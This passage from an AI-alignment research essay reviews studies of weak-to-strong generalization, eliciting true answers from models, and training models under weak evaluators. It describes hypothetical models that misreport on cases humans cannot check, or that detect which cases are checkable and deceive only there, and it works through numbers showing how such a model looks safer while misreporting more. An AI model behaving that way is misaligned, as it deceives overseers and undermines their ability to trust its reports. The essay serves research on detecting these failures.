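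*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much students rely on pretraining. The students were trained from 154 versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at successive points during pretraining. They judged which of two replies was more helpful or less harmful. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia versions failed to beat their weak supervisor. Students built on later versions beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off.

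More pretraining gives a model both more answers and better concepts for working out answers, so this result does not show which of the two matters. Researchers could separate them by removing the relevant text from the pretraining data. Yao and colleagues also found signs of a threshold. In their simulations, a student is a direction that training should turn towards the true direction. Students that started with a correlation of 0.1 with the true direction never beat the supervisor, while those that started at 0.7 or above soon did. If hidden cases depend on concepts that pretraining barely covered, they could fall below such a threshold even when every visible case lies above it.

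Goel and colleagues found that students also gain by learning things that their supervisors know and they don't. On the training data, this contributed at least as much to their gains as drawing out what they already knew. A human rater has little such knowledge to pass on about cases that no human understands.

### Ideas that nobody has

A weak rater lacks time, training or information that someone else has, whereas a hidden blind spot may involve an idea that nobody has. Christiano and colleagues explain why this matters with a variation on the SmartVault, their imaginary AI-run building, in which a human operator tampers with the camera and then supplies the true labels. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will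 disagree with the labels, so training will discourage it.

But a reporter could instead simulate a person who checks all 100 flaws. It would do as well as an honest reporter on every case the operator can label, but it would still fail if the AI relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistance would let the operator label more cases, but a reporter could then simulate a person with that assistance.

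Christiano and colleagues offer this as a worst case, not a forecast. It shows that the upper end of the bound is possible. With *p* at 0, *q* at 1 and 40% of cases visible, the model would misreport on 60% of the blind spot and still have a perfect record on every case anyone could score.

### Models that guess which cases people can check

A model could also recognise which cases are checkable and behave differently on them. *Testbed evals*, an essay on testing AI safety indirectly, points out that some behaviour is too dangerous to observe directly, so developers have to test models in settings where no real harm is possible. This is especially difficult if a model deliberately waits for a better opportunity.

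Suppose a model guesses correctly 90% of the time whether anyone can check its answer, and misreports whenever it thinks nobody can. It misreports on 10% of visible cases and 90% of hidden ones. With *v* at 0.4, its overall rate is 58%, although the experimenter sees the same 10% as before. If it guesses correctly 99% of the time, the visible rate falls to 1%, so the model looks much safer, but the overall rate rises to about 60%.

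This pattern would not prove exploitation, because a model that merely copies labels could produce it too. Benchmark questions tend to have short, definite answers, familiar formats and accurate labels. The model could learn to answer truthfully when a question looks like a benchmark question and to repeat its raters' mistakes otherwise. An experimenter could test for either tendency by rewriting questions with known answers to look like open problems. If misreports rose, that would show that the model responds to how checkable a question looks, but not why.

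### Elicitation on less convenient data

Two studies from 2026 came closer to hidden cases by changing conditions that benchmarks normally hold fixed. In February, Canavan and colleagues tested methods for getting true answers from a model on tasks that people cannot label. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no labels. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* uses labels from a much easier task, in this case comparing two numbers, and relies on the result carrying over to the harder task.

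Canavan and colleagues argue that standard benchmarks flatter these methods. In a typical benchmark, truth is the most noticeable feature of the data, true and false examples are equally common, and the model can answer every question. The researchers built datasets that lacked each of these properties and tested prompts and probes on Llama 3.1 models:

| What the data lacked | How the researchers removed it | Result |
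|---|---|---|
| Truth as the most noticeable feature | A professor endorsed one of two maths solutions, picked at random | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Balanced examples | 99% or 100% of the command sequences used for training were safe | Only an easy-to-hard probe on the larger model detected malicious ones with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Questions the model can answer | Political value judgements mixed with maths solutions | Methods were about as confident on the value judgements as on the maths |

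Less noticeable features lowered scores less. Changing a solution's punctuation usually lowered scores by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers also took a collection of politicians' statements and asked whether each one was factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

The results on imbalanced data were harder to predict. A popular type of unsupervised probe compares the model's activations when "yes" follows a claim with its activations when "no" follows it. To avoid detecting only the word, the probe first subtracts the average activation for each word. If every training claim is correct, "yes" is always true and "no" always false, so the subtraction should also remove the signal for truth. Probes did get worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution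 was wrong, which should have caused the same problem, they did at least as well as on balanced data.

For value judgements, the researchers measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the maths solutions. This share would be close to 1 for a method that gave confident scores only on maths, and 0.5 for one that treated both kinds of claim alike. It was below 0.6 for every method, even though some were good at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones. Combining methods helped in some cases, but not reliably.

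These results are evidence against assuming that hidden cases resemble visible ones, since modest changes to the data made the methods fail. But Canavan and colleagues could see the failures only because they had the answers. They also used answers to set up the probes. They chose which layer of the model to read by checking where one method worked best on the original maths questions. An unsupervised probe doesn't show whether a high score means true or false, so they picked whichever reading gave the higher AUC. The wrong reading would have turned an AUC of 0.8 into 0.2, and on hidden cases nobody would know which reading was right.

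The study therefore does not show how well these methods would work if developers had to make such choices blind. Value judgements also cannot substitute for questions whose right answer only the model knows. Canavan and colleagues did not test models that try to interfere with elicitation. They warn that when people cannot test a method on the real task, they might not notice that it is inadequate until it fails catastrophically.

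### Describing a stronger rater to the model

In August, Harris and colleagues tried to improve behaviour under strong oversight using only feedback from weaker evaluators. In *evaluation-conditioned training*, each training prompt describes the evaluator that gave the feedback. At deployment, developers describe a better evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned how its answers should vary with the evaluator, it may adapt them to the better one.

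One experiment used the suggestible evaluator described earlier, which rewards a model for agreeing with a user's sums. Each prompt gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, from 33% to 100% in training and 0% in the final test. For comparison, Harris and colleagues trained some models without the percentage and others with percentages that did not match the rewards. These are the averages over nine runs, with standard deviations:

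| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 47.9% ± 2.3 | 51.5% ± 2.8 |
| Mismatched descriptions | 47.6% ± 5.0 | 48.4% ± 5.6 |
| Correct descriptions | 21.6% ± 15.8 | 73.8% ± 19.3 |

The spread in the last row is large because six runs learned to use the description and three did not. When the researchers varied the percentage, false agreement rose as the described evaluator became more suggestible.

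The reward rule makes the step to stronger oversight smaller than it sounds. In half of the training range, where the prompt gave a percentage below about 67%, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more than accepting it. A model could learn to reject wrong sums whenever the percentage was below 67%, and apply the same rule at 0%. In a hidden blind spot, no evaluator in training would reward the true answer over a convincing false one, so the experiment does not show whether describing a better evaluator would help there.

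Harris and colleagues also needed known sums to calculate the rewards, to score the final models, and to choose which version of each model to keep. They made that choice using regular tests at a suggestibility level outside the training range. A developer facing hidden cases could do none of this. The developer might notice that the three failed models ignored the description, but could not identify a model that responded to the description and still gave false answers.

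Their other experiment had no answer key, so its scores can show only how an AI judge rated the answers. They trained a Llama model on political writing with four different slants, and each training prompt named the slant that its evaluator favoured. The test prompts described an unbiased evaluator. The judge rated the model's answers even-handed on 64.8% of 1,350 pairs of prompts, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the evaluator descriptions. The original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the method undid only part of the drop. The judge came from the same family as the model that wrote the training data, and Harris and colleagues caution that it may have favoured a familiar style.

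Harris and colleagues also consider whether a model would believe in an evaluator that does not exist. The model might use the description only to work out which real evaluator it faces, and then answer for the best one it considers plausible. They expect models to take hypothetical evaluators somewhat seriously but are uncertain. The addition experiment hardly tests this, because a strict checker of one-digit sums is easy to believe in. An evaluator who can catch errors that no human understands would be much harder to believe in.

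Researchers could make both designs more realistic by restoring the rule that experts stay out until the end. One team would choose the methods, the settings and the final model without seeing any answers, and predict how reliable the model would be. A second team would then score the model once. The difference between the predicted and measured reliability would show how far developers misjudge a model they cannot check, at least on questions that someone else can check.
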